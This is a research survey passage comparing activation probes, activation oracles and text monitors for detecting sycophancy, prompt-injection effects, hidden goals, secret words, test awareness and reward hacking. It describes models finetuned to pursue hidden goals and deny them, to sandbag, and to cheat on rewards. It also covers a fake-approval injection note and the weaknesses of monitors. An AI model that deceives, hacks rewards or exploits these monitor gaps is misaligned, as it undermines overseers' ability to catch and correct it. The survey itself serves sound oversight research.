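A probe's score alone can't show that activations helped, so researchers compare the probe with a black-box monitor, which uses only text. Parrack and colleagues (2025) benchmarked deception probes by their "black-to-white performance boost", the improvement a monitor gains from access to the model's internals. If a judge has an AUROC of 0.90 from the text and 0.93 with a probe's scores added, the boost is 0.03. If the judge had started at 0.80, the same final score would give a boost of 0.13, so a large boost may only mean that the text monitor was poor. For this reason, Gao doesn't treat the gain from adding a probe to a word-based classifier as evidence of privileged information.

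Comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites several studies, including the 2025 benchmark, in which probes did at least as well as black-box monitors. It also cites a study in which access to internals didn't help an AI agent audit other models. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared six methods, including language-model monitors, on seven tasks about models' written reasoning, and no method did best on all seven.

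Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether monitors could tell when an AI agent was working on a hidden task instead of its user's. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the largest Qwen model, the probe outperformed a monitor based on Kimi K3 by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of steps it caught after the agent had turned to the hidden task.

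The text monitor had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning. The agent had received an instruction to carry out the hidden task, and its activations could reflect that instruction. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from information that the monitor lacked.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* compares linear probes with the same models' answers to prompts. The researchers trained one probe for each of five open models on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, then tested the probes on real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. Where a fix had changed a single function, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher in 61% to 67% of cases. They outperformed the same models' yes-or-no probabilities under every prompt the researchers tried. The signal was still weak, since guessing would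 score 50%, and the probes were trained on labelled examples while the prompted models were given none.

Some methods turn activations into words instead of scores. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two methods that insert activations into a language model, which then answers questions about them. A typical question asked for the currency of a country mentioned in the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method was correct 64% of the time, the same as when Llama read the text. With Ministral 8B, the better method was correct 61% of the time, compared with 68% for reading the text.

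Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and asked the questions about the reconstruction. On most tasks this worked about as well as the better method, so that method may have done little more than recover the text. When the model that produced the activations and the model that described them had learned different facts, the answers often reflected what the describing model had learned.

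### Would the answer have changed without the hint?

To test whether activations hold information beyond the text, researchers need a label that the text doesn't reveal. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, got such labels by running each model twice. Their first task concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The model reads a forum post and says whether its author was in the wrong. The user adds a hint in one run, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think", but not in the other.

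The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. A case is positive if the model answered differently without the hint, and negative if it gave the same answer. Transcripts of both kinds therefore contain a hint and a matching answer, and neither kind contains written reasoning.

The second task uses prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent retrieves. The agent reviews a proposed code change, and a note in the retrieved data says that a human has already approved the change and that the agent should accept it. The monitor has to detect whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. The study tests four models on sycophancy but only two on prompt injection, because the larger two accepted or rejected nearly every change.

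The monitor is a small set of weights added to the model, which become active only after the conversation ends. It can use everything the model has stored about the conversation, and it answers questions such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" with "Yes" or "No". In a preliminary test, the researchers added a random vector to the model's activations with either a positive or negative sign. The monitor learned to report the sign, which it could not have read from the text.

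Three controls change the activations while preserving much of the conversation:

- **Paraphrased:** a language model rewords the user's message. In the injection task, the retrieved data also appear in a different format.
- **Serialized:** the wording stays the same, but the whole conversation appears inside a single user message.
- **System-prompted:** the conversation stays the same, but a system prompt first tells the model that it is seeing a replay.

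For each control, the researchers trained and tested a separate monitor on the changed conversations to predict what had happened in the original ones. They also tested two baselines that required no training. In one, they asked the model the monitor's question directly. The other, the answer margin, measured how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer to the alternative when it gave its original reply.

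| AUROC | Sycophancy, Qwen3 14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3 32B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | Injection, Qwen3 14B | Injection, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Monitor, serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
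| Monitor, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Monitor, original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The monitor with the original activations beat every control in all six settings, but it led the strongest control by only 0.004 to 0.014. Over five repetitions with different data splits, the 95% confidence interval for its lead was entirely above zero in 16 of the 18 comparisons with controls.

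The models' own answers were much worse, even though the original conversation was in their context. On sycophancy, the answer margin did far better than those answers without any labelled examples. A weak preference for the hinted answer is a good sign that the model would have chosen differently without the hint, but the model uses this information poorly when asked. The margin was much less useful for prompt injection in Qwen3 14B, where it scored 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the trained monitor.

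The controls also use activations, so the small lead over them doesn't mean that activations are nearly useless. In the controls, the same model processes almost the same conversation again and probably computes much of the same information, as the information ceiling would lead one to expect. Oldfield and colleagues relied on this when they obtained the "original" activations by replaying the exact conversation, which they found worked almost as well as using the live ones. The experiment doesn't show how well a different model could do from the text after training on the same 7,000 to 8,000 sycophancy examples.

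The original activations often helped more when the model's behaviour depended on wording. With Qwen3 14B, paraphrasing the post changed the label in 172 of the 985 sycophancy test cases. These cases were harder for every method, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on them than on the other cases, depending on the model. The monitor with the original activations had the highest average on these cases for all four models, often by a wider margin than on the full test. The model may have been close to undecided in these cases, so that small details of the original run mattered.

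Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on runs of Qwen3 14B without a hint, to predict whether a given hint would change its answer. The original activations helped there too, so their advantage doesn't depend on observing the model while it follows the hint.

Denamganaï ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions and found that a linear probe could detect from one activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer. Three methods that turn activations into text recovered little of this information. One of them, a natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in English and is trained by having a second model rebuild the activation from the description. Its descriptions never mentioned the hint.

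### When the same denial is true or false

A model with a hidden goal may deny having it in the same words as a model without that goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues created this situation with eight finetuned versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each of which pursues a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations on AI safety questions, and denies it when asked. In one comparison, two models denied the same goal but only one had it, and a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor given only the denials can't do this without information about how each model was trained.

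The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts of a different kind, in which the conversation itself shows whether a statement is false. Their most flexible design, a small transformer that reads many tokens at six layers, had a median AUROC of 0.908 across the eight models. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on such models, so a failed probe doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

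Asking the model worked just as well, as long as the researchers used probabilities instead of the written reply. They followed each denial with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913. The model's written replies can continue to deny its goal while the probability of an admission rises enough to distinguish a false denial from a true one.

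One of the eight models had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behave normally with free users. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe caught only 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in some sense, the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An audit could miss a hidden goal for the same reason if none of its test conversations activate it.

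### Hidden words

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva finetuned 20 copies of Qwen3 8B to each keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". Half learned to give hints without saying the word, and the other half learned to refuse requests for it.

Linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even from replies to unrelated requests. But the training and test data both included passages from the same finetuned copies of the model. A probe could therefore recognise a copy by other traces of its finetuning, without detecting the concept behind the secret word, such as a leaf. Testing the probe on a copy that was finetuned to keep the same word secret, but wasn't used to train the probe, could rule this out.

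Bersia and Gaintseva also used activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3 8B named the secret word in 93% of cases when the copies that had learned to give hints wrote a hint. Some of these hints may also have revealed the word to an ordinary reader, but the oracle still often named it when the copies wrote uninformative text instead.

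Oracles did worse when they were trained on activations from the model they would later examine. For copies that gave hints and had been finetuned only on the word game, the oracle trained on the original model found the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with a different word found it in 71%, and those trained on a copy with the same word found it in only 35%. The word was still detectable in the last group's own activations, so these oracles had the information but did not report it. Since every activation in their training carried traces of the same word, they may have learned to ignore it. For copies that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

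### Unspoken awareness of being tested

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues tested whether activations show that a model has recognised a test when it does not say so. They trained Qwen3.5 27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test or the sign in its reasoning. The sign served as the label, which detectors had to predict from earlier activations. They built the detectors on the original model, in which the sign has no such meaning.

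The best of ten probes was a mean-difference direction based on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test. Its median AUROC over four datasets was only 0.66. It scored 0.79 on ordinary chatbot conversations and 0.85 on a reasoning benchmark, but 0.51 and 0.53 on two datasets meant to study test awareness. The 0.85 isn't good evidence, because prompts in that benchmark begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

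The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words that the model is likely to produce later, did somewhat better, with a median of 0.72. Activation oracles reached 0.63. These are the best results from several options for each method, so they may be slightly too high. They could also be too low, because all three methods work best just before the model starts reasoning, and the model may recognise some tests only later. The detectors might also have done better if the researchers had built them on the finetuned model.

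### Reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports better results for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by copying an answer key. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for ordinary texts that scored highly along it. One text described computers built to do well on speed tests but not in normal use, and another described an image-processing model that cheated by hiding information in its output. This suggests that the direction captures a general idea of cheating and not just a pattern in the code.

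Goodfire tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they monitor the written reasoning. But a detector that flagged every run would also catch those cases, and at these rates at least half of its flags would be right. The extra cases are evidence for probes only if both methods raise false alarms equally often.

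A company could also miss reward hacking because a model's written reasoning doesn't match the computation behind its answer. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, probes could identify a model's final answer while the model was still writing out its reasoning. Stopping the reasoning early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The model does eventually state the answer, so the probe only reveals it sooner.

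### How can anyone know what a model is hiding?

To score a detector of hidden content, researchers need to know what the model is hiding, which is easiest if they put it there themselves. Anthropic described its sleeper agents as "intentionally-created proxies" for models that might become deceptive on their own. But finetuning a model on one secret can leave strong traces throughout it, and the hidden-word probes may have detected such traces. A model that learned to conceal something as a side effect of ordinary training might have weaker traces, or none that resemble those in the proxies.

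Deliberate training doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on one model finetuned to underperform at mathematics and deny it. The probe's AUROC on the denials was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when they added an example of the underperformance to the conversation. They argue that the probe was right the first time, because the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming until it saw the example. If so, they had labelled some sincere denials as lies. The result could also mean that the probe misses lies unless the conversation contains a strong clue.

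The sign § has a similar problem. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used it in 5% of answers, but in 94% when the system prompt said that it was being tested. Without such a statement, the sign mostly follows cues such as a multiple-choice format. The original model also expressed suspicion in its reasoning about the purpose of some harmful requests, yet the finetuned model rarely used the sign for them. If the finetuned model had recognised these requests as tests without using the sign, a probe that correctly detected this would be marked wrong.

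Researchers can avoid special finetuning by using falsehoods that a model already produces. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the answers as truthful or deceptive. All four of their probe designs scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. These falsehoods are closer to unprompted concealment than hiding a secret word is. But because Claude labeled the answers from the text alone, the test can't show that activations reveal something no text monitor could find. It shows that a probe can detect falsehoods when the only available judges share the monitored model's censorship.

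A probe that works on one kind of lie may fail on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a probe trained on simple facts, paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, transferred well to a case in which a model concealed insider trading. But on questions from the honesty benchmark MASK about facts the model knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.
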